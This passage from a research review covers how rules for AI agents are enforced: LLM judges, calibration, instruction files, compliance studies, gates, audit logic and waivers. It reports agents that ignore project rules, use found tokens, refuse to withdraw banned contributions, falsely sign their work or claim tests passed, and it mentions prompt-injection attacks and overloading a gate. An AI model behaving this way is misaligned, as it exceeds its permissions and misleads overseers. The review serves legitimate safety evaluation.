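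Performance depended heavily on the kind of violation. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a seven-billion-parameter judge distinguished violations of the personal-data rule from compliant emails with an AUC of 0.98. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in that set but only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both. A company should therefore test even a well-regarded judge on violations of the company's own rule. Ray also found that inputs designed to mislead the judge significantly raised the miss rate of most judges tested with them.

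### What calibration certifies

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a limit. It needs a sample of known violations. Suppose a company has 99 of them and will accept a miss rate of 10%. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten, so the probability of a miss is 10%. With n known violations and a limit of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

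k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋, rounded down to a whole number.

The guarantee holds for any judge, however it computes its scores, but only if future violations resemble the sample. It limits the average miss rate across the samples the company might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a higher rate. It does not limit false blocks.

A useless judge can therefore pass, because a gate that blocks everything misses no violations. If k is zero, the method sets the threshold so low that the gate blocks everything. A 5% limit needs at least 19 known violations to avoid this. Ray repeatedly calibrated each judge on half of the 35 AgentDojo violations, which is too few, so all 23 judges blocked everything at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant cases.

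Longer tasks need more calibration data. To keep the risk of any miss in a 20-step task below 10%, the simplest method divides that limit equally among the steps. This allows a 0.5% miss rate at each step, and calibration then requires at least 199 known violations. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids this division, but the company then needs a sample of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

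### When a block changes what the agent does next

These error rates are measured on a fixed set of cases, but an agent may change its behaviour when the gate blocks it. If the gate refuses an email containing a customer's name, the agent may describe her instead, and the judge may be worse at recognising descriptions than names. The miss rate measured on past emails would then be too low.

Ray proves that records from an agent without a gate can't show how the agent will respond to being blocked. Suppose two agents behave identically as long as nothing blocks them, and the judge gives their actions the same scores. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Their records without the gate are the same, so the company can't determine which agent it has by any analysis of them. It has to run the agent with the gate in place.

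Ray did this in AgentDojo, with 949 runs for each setting and planted text trying to hijack the agent in every run.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Seven-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Three-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge, which ran with a higher threshold, interfered much less, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

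Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks with and without the smaller judge. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with the gate in five. Ray takes those five as proof that blocking an action can send the agent down a different path to a violation. Some of the five may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments on the same tasks.

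### Can a judge be better than the people who disagree?

All these error rates are meaningful only if somebody knows the right answer. If people disagree about what a rule means, a judge can't match all of them. If two reviewers disagree on a share d of cases, the judge agrees with exactly one of them on each of those cases, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 1 − d/2.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured this disagreement on simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Two people read the same policy, judged whether the agent had complied with it in 120 conversations, and agreed on 65%. After settling on a more precise criterion together, they judged the conversations again and agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.31. By the formula above, no judge could match these two people more than about 87% of the time on average.

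The automated evaluators fell well short of that. After the two reviewers resolved their differences, Im compared their labels with those of four evaluators, including one model judge that was given the policy and one that wasn't. After weighting for how Im had chosen the sample, no evaluator matched the reviewers' labels on more than 67.2% of conversations. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 68.8%. Human disagreement doesn't explain why these evaluators did no better than a constant answer, though it may limit how good a judge can become on this policy.

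A model judge can also fail on cases where people agree. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked 208 verdicts on four rules for a flight-booking agent, such as asking for explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The annotators, who were among the researchers, agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.985). The model judge matched their shared answer in only 39.6% of cases. Every violation of the confirmation rule that it reported in this sample was a false alarm.

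The results in *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, fit the objection better. Five experts labelled 100 traces and were unanimous on 68. The judge's labels matched theirs on 67 of those 68, so most of its disagreements with the majority came in cases where the experts themselves disagreed. In a second sample, an expert confirmed 36 of the 50 violations the judge had reported and found none that it had missed.

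When violations are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree about almost every action. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 1,000 actions and never flag the same one. They agree on 98% of the actions, but kappa is about −0.01 because they would agree about as often by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives this effect as one reason why kappa between Google's Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators ranged from 0.85 on a rule about reading files to about zero on others. *SpecEval* (2025) had the same difficulty with rare violations, so its more useful result is that human raters agreed with the model judges at least as well as they agreed with one another.

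Consistent judgement has some value even when people dispute what a rule means. If two reviewers differ on a quarter of cases, whether an email goes out may depend on which of them is on duty. The main judge in Im's experiment gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and this one passed all 11 conversations in which the reviewers found that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. A stronger judge passed six of them. When it was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

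A company can find and correct such errors if it logs each verdict with the email, the reason and the version of the policy. The stated reason may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but staff can still check whether it cites the right rule. Park and colleagues improved their judge by studying the prompts it had got wrong and adding about ten lines of rules and examples to the policy, which took roughly 15 minutes. Staff can also look for cases they disagree on, decide each one and add it to the policy as an example. New doubtful cases will keep appearing because of open texture, but the company needs to decide only once whether "the nurse above the bakery" counts as personal data.

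## How well agents follow rules that are only written down

Gates and judges check an agent's actions from outside. Many projects instead write their rules in a file and rely on the agent to follow them.

### What projects write in instruction files

An instruction file is a text document in a project's repository that tells coding agents how to work there. The two most common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that several agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories in October 2026. It found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. When a project had both, CLAUDE.md usually just pointed to AGENTS.md.

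Zarzycki treated the two files in a repository as one set of instructions. The median set has 818 words, and 98.2% of sets include at least one rule. On average, just over half of the statements in a set are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. About half of the sets include an instruction for the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished, and 77.8% include a prohibition.

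Of the instructions, 74.0% come without a reason, so an agent has little guidance when a rule doesn't quite fit the case. Rules also conflict between projects. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI tool and 3.5% require it.

Language models labelled the statements as rules or descriptions and by subject. A human reviewer agreed with 82% to 83% of the rule-or-description labels, but with at most half of the subject labels. The figures on how many rules there are are therefore more reliable than those on what the rules are about.

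### Why the text does not bind the agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the tool calls the model makes and assembles the model's input. At the start of a session, the harness looks for an instruction file with the name it recognises and adds the contents to that input, so the model doesn't have to open the file. Rules kept elsewhere, such as in a project's CONTRIBUTING.md, reach the model only if it opens the file that contains them.

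Once loaded, a rule is just part of the text the model reads, along with the user's request, the project's code and the output of earlier commands, and nothing checks the model's next action against it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives two common reasons why agents break clear rules: instructions lose influence over a long session, and nearby code may follow a different convention. The instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, for instance, forbids the command `npm run compile`, but a model trained on many projects where such commands are routine may run it anyway.

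Claude Code also has built-in controls, including a "deny" setting that blocks a named command before it runs. Yan (2026) found in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* that these controls could enforce between about 4% and 16% of the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule.

A deny setting can enforce "Never run npm publish", the command that releases a package to the public. It can't enforce a rule to run that command only for a planned release, because it would block the command every time. It also can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't check a commit's contents. A project could enforce some of these rules with its own scripts or merge checks, which Yan did not count. But the rules look alike in the file, and nothing shows the developer writing them which ones are enforced by a control.

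### Finding the rules and following them

Dang and colleagues used SWE-CC, whose checkers are built from project documentation, to measure how often agents comply. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked on 500 tasks in each of two agent frameworks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. Each task required the agent to fix a reported problem, commit the change and write a merge request description.

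Each combination ran under two settings. In the first, the agent received the URLs of the project's policy documents and was told to consult them before starting. In the second, it received a local file that already listed the atomic rules and was told to read it.

In the first setting, the agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. They tried to fetch a policy document in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of its text in 12.6%, partly because the frameworks cut off long output. In the second setting, they opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by an average of 8.75 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. The agents still violated about 34% of the applicable rules, so giving them the rules removed only about a fifth of the violations.

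The gain depended on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Compliance when agents had to find the rules | Compliance with the rules handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Commit conventions | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 85–86% |
| Contributions made with AI | 15–21% | 27–31% |

The ranges cover the two frameworks. Models already write code in a conventional style, so the style rules changed little. Commit conventions differ between projects and are easy to follow once known. In both settings, agents complied least with the rules on AI contributions, such as a duty to disclose which tools were used.

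In runs that solved the task, about half of the violations came before the final commit and are visible only in the trace. The overall violation rate is approximate, since reviewers rejected about one in eight of the checkers they examined. The comparison between the settings is more reliable because the same checkers scored both.

### Rules that add work and rules that stop it

Yang, He and Zhou (July 2026) looked more closely at the rules agents follow least. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* uses 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that regulate AI contributions. Some of these projects require contributors to disclose AI assistance or run certain checks. Others require a person to do a particular step, or ban AI contributions altogether.

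The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and OpenAI's Codex with either GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.5. In the unaided runs, they received an ordinary copy of the project and an issue to fix, with no hint that a policy existed. They opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting any AGENTS.md that the harness had loaded automatically. Of the 248 violations in these runs, 242 occurred in runs where the agent never opened the policy.

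The researchers then tested ways to help the agents comply. In one condition, they quoted the relevant rule word for word in AGENTS.md. In another, they let the agent finish and, if it had broken the rule, sent it one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents. The last column includes both the runs that complied unaided and those that complied after the message.

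| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI assistance | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute with AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose AI assistance but had almost no effect on whether they ran the checks. Correcting agents after they skipped the checks worked much better. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in only 4% of unaided runs, but in all 27 cases in which the researchers pointed out the omission. But when the researchers told GPT-5.5 that a project banned AI contributions and asked it to withdraw, it kept its contribution in all 30 cases.

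Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work more readily than instructions that undo it. They suggest that training may reward agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. Another explanation is that a ban conflicts with the user's request for the fix, while a duty to disclose does not. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The samples are also small, with only nine or ten runs per agent for the rule about leaving a step to a person. Even 0 compliant runs out of 30 would be compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 11.6%.

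Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce bans outside the agent, for example with a merge check, a compulsory human review or a program that closes merge requests written by AI. An automatic check must first recognise the AI's work, and the agents' own statements are unreliable. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI had been used. The harness could prevent the false signatures by inserting the name of the model it is running.

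### A rules file and a gate in the same experiment

In October 2026, Dhuri tested whether a rules file works as a security control (*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, 2026). Dhuri preregistered the study by archiving its hypotheses and analysis code before the first counted run. The study tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

The main part used 20 small web applications for tasks such as payments and scheduling. Claude Code worked on all 20 and the other agents on about 12 each. Every application came with a three-step programming task and a set of tests that the agents could not read. The experiment had three conditions: no file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. The neutral file separated the effect of the rules from the effect of having more text to read.

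| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

The figures are average shares of hidden tests passed at the end of the task. Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score under the rules file because it strictly followed one rule. That rule required any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment, to demand a unique key, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. The file also required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations where the task had not specified it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the program rejected their requests.

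Codex CLI's reading is defensible, because the file also told agents to choose "the strictest reading" of an ambiguous requirement. Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests and did not intend them to conflict. Clearer wording might have avoided the problem. Still, the other three agents read the same words differently, so a team can't tell from one agent's behaviour how another will interpret its rules. Strict obedience also does harm when an instruction file is out of date.

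Codex CLI's own reports did not reveal the problem. In 11 of its 36 steps under the rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass. These 11 steps come from only four applications, because an error in the first step carried over into later ones.

Dhuri mainly wanted to learn whether the file would reduce bugs such as unsafe database queries. The automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code, but all were false alarms. No arm had any real bugs of these kinds, so the experiment could not test whether the file reduces them.

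### What happened at the boundaries

The second part placed agents in front of something they were not supposed to do. Gemini CLI did not take part because its prepaid credit had run out. The other three met four boundaries:

- A service refused a request, and the documentation mentioned an older route, marked "do not use", that would have worked.
- The agent's access token was unusable, but a more powerful one lay in a file nearby, next to a description of a command that would delete data.
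- Text that the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package for a job that needed none.

For the first three, Dhuri built a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate blocked and logged any request that matched a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a language model. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts to study the rules file by itself, so the results don't show what those prompts would have stopped. In this part, the file also had an extra line about the boundary in question.

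The plan was to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate. By mistake, Dhuri's script ran them only with it, and ran the neutral arm only without it:

| Arm | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file | Yes | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | Yes | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral file | No | 45 | 7 | 7 |

Agents made forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 single-step runs behind the gate. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, which sent 11 forbidden requests in total, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven runs, although the service itself rejected them in three of those. No arm had a gate for the invented package, and one agent, in the neutral arm, added it to its program's list of required packages.

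The script error prevented the most important comparison, so it is unknown how often agents with no file, or with the rules file, would have crossed an unenforced boundary. Each refusal also revealed the gate's presence, which may have changed what the agent tried next.

The samples were also too small. Each arm had 15 runs per boundary, fewer than the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for a verdict. If the true rates of forbidden attempts were 3 in 45 without the file and 2 in 45 with it, a study would need roughly 1,700 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

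One result suggests that the file did influence behaviour. In all five runs at the second boundary without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. The file told the agent never to use a credential it had not been given for the task, and in five runs with it, no found token reached the service. The agent tried once, with an administrator's token, but the gate stopped it. This was one of many secondary measures, and Dhuri plans to test it again with more runs.

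### Does a rule inside the agent count as enforcement?

Researchers disagree about what follows from such results. *The Two Boundaries* (April 2026) argues that only a mechanism outside the model can govern an agent's actions in the world. Its title refers to the limit of what a system can do and the limit of what its rules cover. If different people maintain the two separately, some actions will fall outside the rules, as when a filter checks an agent's emails but not what it sends through a browser.

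On this view, training and instructions only make violations less likely, and small probabilities add up over a long task. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The paper proposes giving the agent's program no direct means of acting. The program can only submit a structured description of a proposed action to a single outside component, which checks the description and either carries out the action or refuses, so no action can bypass the check. The paper acknowledges that such a system will enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one, and that most existing agents would need a redesign. It also describes training as a useful complement, because the outside component does not control a model's statements.

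*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) builds the compliance check into the agent's own reasoning. Before each important action, the agent is prompted to review the relevant rules, reason about whether the action complies, and then proceed, revise its plan or refer the decision to a person. It must also record its reasoning for later audit. The paper argues from psychology that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalized them, and that an employee who understands a rule's purpose can apply it to a case its author never considered.

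Bandara and colleagues tested this on agents that manage orders for a supermarket chain, with seven rules and four scenarios. The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs. This is promising, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 99%. The experiment had no condition with external enforcement, so it can't support their conclusion that rules in the agent's reasoning produce more consistent and robust compliance than external enforcement.

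The scenarios also support the case for a gate more than the researchers acknowledge. In one, a rule required human approval for orders above $10,000, and an agent had an order for $45,000. In one run out of ten, the agent retrieved the right rule but did not refer the order to a person. A program that compares the order's value with the limit would not make this mistake. In another scenario, an agent avoided a supplier that was not on the approved list. The rule explicitly limited agents to listed suppliers, but Bandara and colleagues present the agent's choice as applying a rule to an unforeseen case.

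Sharma comes closest to a direct comparison. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks under three conditions. With the project's rules only in AGENTS.md, 67.0% of the agent's final changes had no violations. When a second language model reviewed each change and gave feedback, the figure fell to 50.3%. The third condition used Sharma's system, ContextCov, which translates the rules into programs that block forbidden commands and report other violations to the agent. In that condition, 88.3% of changes had no violations, and the agent solved slightly more tasks than with the file alone.

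These figures are biased in ContextCov's favor because its own checks defined what counted as a violation, and the agent had up to five rounds to satisfy those checks before they scored it. People who examined a sample of the violations the checks had reported in existing code confirmed 83%. The experiment shows that agents can correct their work when a program identifies a specific fault, but it probably overstates how much closer they came to what the rule writers wanted. It did not test an agent that reviews its own actions in the way Bandara and colleagues propose.

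The evidence favours an external gate for forbidden actions that a program can recognise. Agents sometimes attempt such actions even when they have been given the rule, and they rarely give up finished work when told to. Putting rules into the agent's text or reasoning is most justified where no exact check exists, as with most of the security rules that Yan examined. It is also an easy way to prevent ordinary mistakes, as the improvement in commit messages shows.

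The two methods can work together, and Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic check where a company can't accept decisions that vary. The supermarket's agent could use its judgement to choose among approved suppliers and explain its choice, while a gate holds every order above $10,000 until a manager approves it.

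## Managing rules that are only partly enforced

The supermarket can enforce its $10,000 limit exactly, but it can only encourage its agents to choose well among approved suppliers. Many rules fall between these two. A check covers only part of what the rule requires, or only some of the actions it applies to, and the organisation has to decide how to handle the rest.

### Why a checker needs a third verdict

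Suppose a checker examines 1,000 emails under the personal-data rule. It finds that 900 comply and 20 break the rule, but it can't check the other 80 because their attachments are encrypted. The company would report a violation rate of 2% if it counted those 80 as compliant, or 10% if it counted them as violations. Even if the checker made no mistakes on the other 920, the true rate could be anywhere in that range, and readers can only know this if the company reports the 80 separately.

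The choice also affects how people behave. If "undetermined" counts as "satisfied", a team with a broken logger gets a better record than a team with a working one, and an agent can pass a check by leaving out the field the check reads. If it counts as "violated", the gate stops compliant work whenever a record is incomplete. Staff then get used to overriding the gate, and may override it for real violations too.

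If the checker reports only "undetermined", somebody has to examine the whole case again. The checker should also report which facts are missing.

### What the record leaves open

In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) describe an algorithm that does this. They designed it for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose rules depend on some facts that a hospital's records contain and some that they don't. For example, a hospital may give a dead patient's information to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, but no program can look up that belief.

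The algorithm takes a log L and a policy φ, and returns a "residual policy" ψ containing only what remains to be checked:

reduce(L, φ) = ψ

It treats each basic condition in the policy as true, false or unknown according to the log, then fills in the known values and leaves the unknown conditions in place. This often simplifies the policy, because "A and B" is false if either part is false, and "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other part is unknown.

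Take a rule that an agent may send a patient's record only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment:

doctor(recipient, patient) ∧ treatment(purpose)

A program can check the first condition against a staff list. A person has to check the second, because deciding whether a purpose counts as treatment can require medical judgement.

| Message | Is the recipient the patient's doctor? | Is the purpose treatment? | Verdict | What remains |
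|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unknown | Undetermined | Ask whether the purpose was treatment |
| 2 | No | Unknown | Violated | Nothing |
| 3 | Unknown, because another clinic has the staff list | Unknown | Undetermined | Get the list, then ask about the purpose if the answer is yes |

Nobody has to consider the purpose of message 2, because no answer could make it compliant. Garg and colleagues' version of the rule also permits a message if the patient has consented to it. If the consent register shows that the patient in message 1 consented, that message complies and nobody has to consider its purpose either. Looking up every checkable fact before asking a person anything therefore saves work.

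A rule about all messages is also a problem because there are infinitely many possible messages. The algorithm lists the messages in the log that trigger the rule, checks each one, and keeps the rule in force for any that appear later. Garg and colleagues allow only checkable conditions in the trigger so that the algorithm can compute this list. Somebody would have to rewrite a rule triggered by "if a message is sensitive" to cover every message, with "the message is not sensitive" as one way to comply.

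Later evidence can settle some questions without a person. In one of their examples, a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice makes a request on day 3. An audit on day 7 finds no answer, but the 30 days have not passed, so the residual policy is that the hospital must answer by day 33. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. The next audit confirms the sender and the date. A person must still decide whether the message contains her records, whether the hospital could feasibly have answered on day 3, and whether it could feasibly have answered on day 7.

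Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the residual policy contains only conditions the log could not settle, and that this policy gives the same verdict as the original on every later version of the log. The last guarantee assumes that later versions only add facts. If the hospital corrects an entry, such as a wrong doctor's name in the staff list, it has to start again from the original policy.

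They also distinguish several reasons why a condition may be unknown, each calling for a different response. If the condition concerns a belief or a purpose, the organisation has to ask somebody. If it concerns the future, the organisation has to wait. If another site holds the record, the organisation has to get access to it. If some events may not have been logged, the organisation has to look for other evidence and repair its logging.

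HIPAA has 84 clauses about disclosing information. Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could settle every condition in 17 of them and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A later version of the work, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), tested the algorithm on simulated logs and found it fast enough for practical use. Because the logs were simulated, the test couldn't measure how long people would need to judge the conditions a program can't settle.

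### Levels of enforcement

When a checker finds a violation, the organisation can record it, warn somebody, block the action unless a person overrides the block, or block the action with no override allowed. Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy tool, offers three enforcement levels. Gatekeeper, which applies OPA's rules to requested changes in a Kubernetes system, also has three, listed in its *Handling Constraint Violations*.

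| Level | Gatekeeper | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Record the violation | `dryrun` | Advisory |
| Warn the user | `warn` | Advisory |
| Block unless overridden | – | Soft-mandatory |
| Block always | `deny` | Hard-mandatory |

By default, Gatekeeper blocks violations, while Sentinel only warns about them or logs them. A company that moves a rule from Gatekeeper to Sentinel without setting an enforcement level could stop enforcing it by accident.

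HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* explains that operators set the enforcement level separately from the policy. For example, a policy can restrict releases to business hours without specifying how strictly to apply the restriction. The same policy can therefore be advisory for a test system and hard-mandatory for the live one. Similarly, a Gatekeeper rule can block violations in tests before deployment but only warn about them in the running system.

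The only way to bypass a hard-mandatory policy is to remove it. This is stricter than allowing a recorded override, but removing the policy also ends its protection for everyone else.

Kaptein and colleagues' advice to run a new rule without enforcing it applies here too, and Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* gives the same advice for platform upgrades. Violations go through while enforcement is off, so the organisation should set a date for turning it back on.

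The right level depends on how often the check is correct and what its errors cost. Suppose a share p of a check's alarms are real violations. If allowing a violation costs M and blocking a compliant action costs F, blocking is better than recording when

pM > (1 − p)F.

The email gate with a judge, described earlier, produced 90 correct blocks and 1,998 false ones. Blocking would be worthwhile only if a leaked email did more than about 22 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. A quick override reduces F, the harm from a false block, to a few minutes' delay instead of a lost email. But it also lets some real violations through if people override without looking carefully.

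### When the check fails to run

When a policy engine crashes, loses its connection or responds too slowly, the action either goes ahead ("failing open") or stops ("failing closed"). Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* calls the choice a "direct tradeoff between availability and enforcement".

Gatekeeper fails open by default, because its developers can't know how reliable each user's system will be. The one exception is its check on the labels that administrators use to exempt sections of a Kubernetes system from the rules. That check fails closed, because anyone who can add such a label to a section can bypass every rule in it. It runs only when somebody changes a section, so an outage of the check does much less harm.

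After an outage, an audit can usually find forbidden items that were created, such as a server, because they still exist. But Gatekeeper's audit can't detect that a deletion broke a rule, so a rule against deletion depends much more on the gate than a rule about what may exist.

Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes a risk of the other choice. Suppose somebody deletes every machine in the system. Adding a new machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run until there is a machine to run it on. Administrators can escape by deleting the configuration that sends requests to Gatekeeper, because Kubernetes is designed to keep that configuration outside Gatekeeper's control. Even this may fail if another program automatically restores the configuration.

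Exempting critical parts of the system is one way to avoid this trap, but the dependencies are often hard to see. Running several copies of the engine also helps, unless they all share a machine, a network switch or a power supply.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If the check on the commit rule fails to run, the project can allow the commit and examine it later, because somebody can still rewrite the commit message before the merge. For payments and emails, which the agent can't take back, the company should fail closed. In either case, the log should record that the check did not run. An action that went ahead during an outage has an undetermined verdict, and counting it as a pass would hide the outage in the company's statistics.

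A gate's average downtime can understate the risk of a violation. If a gate is down 0.1% of the time, about 100 of every 100,000 emails will go unchecked. If one email in 1,000 breaks the rule, there is about a one-in-ten chance that those 100 include a violation. But an agent or attacker that can overload the gate can choose when the outage happens and send the forbidden email then.

### Waivers

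Sometimes the organisation wants to allow a violation. The company with the €1,000 payment cap may have to pay an invoice of €1,500 today, for example. If an administrator switches off the cap, the agent can pay anyone any amount until somebody remembers to switch it back on. A waiver solves the problem with much less risk:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Transfer rule, version 3 |
| Permitted departure | One payment of €1,500 to supplier A for invoice 308 |
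| Agent | The accounts-payable agent |
| Valid | 14 December only |
| Approver | The finance director, who has signed in |
| Reason | The invoice falls due today |

The gate checks the proposed payment against every field in the waiver, and once it allows the payment, the waiver can't be used again. If the agent proposes paying €1,501 or paying a different supplier, the ordinary cap applies. Gatekeeper's exemption labels are much broader. Each one covers everything in a section of the system until somebody removes it.

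Koch distinguishes a waiver from several decisions that people might confuse with it. A "concession" accepts a known defect in one specific case. A "dispensation" moves a deadline without changing the duty. Accepting a residual risk means accepting its possible consequences, but a failed test still counts as failed. Deferring a problem leaves it unresolved, so the work may not proceed. If a system records all of these as "approved", nobody can tell afterwards what the approver agreed to.

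In Koch's design, nobody may waive the checks on people's identity, on the integrity of the gate and its records, or on whether evidence belongs to the version in question. Waivers of other rules depend on these checks. If somebody could waive the identity check, for example, a forged approval could justify any further waiver. A company also can't waive legal requirements such as those in the EU AI Act, though it can waive its own rules, such as a payment cap.

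### Human review as a limited resource

Undetermined verdicts, overrides and waivers all take somebody's time. At three minutes each, the email gate's 2,088 blocks would take a person about 104 hours to review. Checking the list of approved recipients first reduced the blocks to 288, which would take about 14 hours.

When a question recurs, one answer can settle many cases. *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, a 2021 follow-up to the HIPAA work, proposes a program that infers a policy from log entries for a person to validate. Auditing the policy leaves people fewer individual entries to read. The program looks for the most restrictive policy that the log satisfies. If the log contains a habitual violation, the inferred policy may permit it, so the reviewer has to check for such violations.

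*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) proposes a framework, derived from 321 sources, for deciding what people should review. Claims that a rule or test can settle, such as whether a commit message is short enough, are "deterministic" and go to automated checks. "Probabilistic" claims, such as whether a new warning reduces violations, go to limited experiments. Under the framework, agents may not by default make decisions in nine areas, including legal matters, privacy, employment, commitments to customers and exceptions to security rules.

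Their experiment did not test this division of labour. It included no approval by people and no rules enforced by code. It put a procedure of about 5,200 characters, distilled from the framework, before each task in a 75-task healthcare-administration benchmark, and covered 8 of the framework's 26 parts fully and 4 partially.

The results varied by model. On tasks that involved asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 6 of 25 without the procedure and 10 with it. GPT-5.6-sol completed 7 either way. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6 completed 2 of 20 tasks without the procedure, 1 with it, and 4 when the researchers replaced it with a single sentence telling the model to re-read whatever it had written to the system. With so few tasks, the difference between 2 and 4 could easily be chance. Johnson and Naimi think that a long procedure takes up capacity that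 a weaker model needs for the task. That would fit these results, but they did not vary capacity directly.

Opus 4.8 did better when given a description of what a complete answer required for each task, completing 17 of 25 tasks. The researchers had refined these descriptions by studying failures on the same tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Without the case-specific facts in the descriptions, the model still completed 12.

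An agent's instructions may also affect how it handles undetermined verdicts. Johnson and Naimi tested a procedure that originally told agents to bring each case to its correct final status and never leave a decision blank. On one task, where a tool wrongly recommended submitting a request, the agent kept failing. Permitting it to override the tool did not help, but it succeeded once the instruction was rewritten so that refusing, gathering more information and escalating to a person all counted as completing the task. An organisation that wants agents to refer doubtful cases to people should check that its other instructions don't treat a referral as unfinished work. Johnson and Naimi have not yet tested whether the new wording makes agents refuse too many valid requests.

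*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system with four levels of review. The system completes "auto" and "spot check" decisions by itself, and suspends "gate" and "hold" decisions for a person to review. In a test on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals, Seck reports that the system decided 10 correctly, although the paper describes two wrong decisions. The system suspended both. Two simpler agents made five or six errors each and flagged none of them. This is encouraging, but a system that suspended every case would also let no error through, so the number of correct decisions that people had to review matters too. Eleven cases are also too few to estimate how often the system would let an error through.

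### Does slow approval get skipped?

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that the cost of governing each change must fall as agents produce more changes, because otherwise people will skip the governance under load. The paper supports this with a model of changes that rely on outdated knowledge about a project, such as a decision that somebody has since reversed. If agents make r changes a day, people can review c of them, and a review catches such a change with probability d, then the number that escape review is

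E = r × f × (1 − ρd), where ρ = min(1, c/r).

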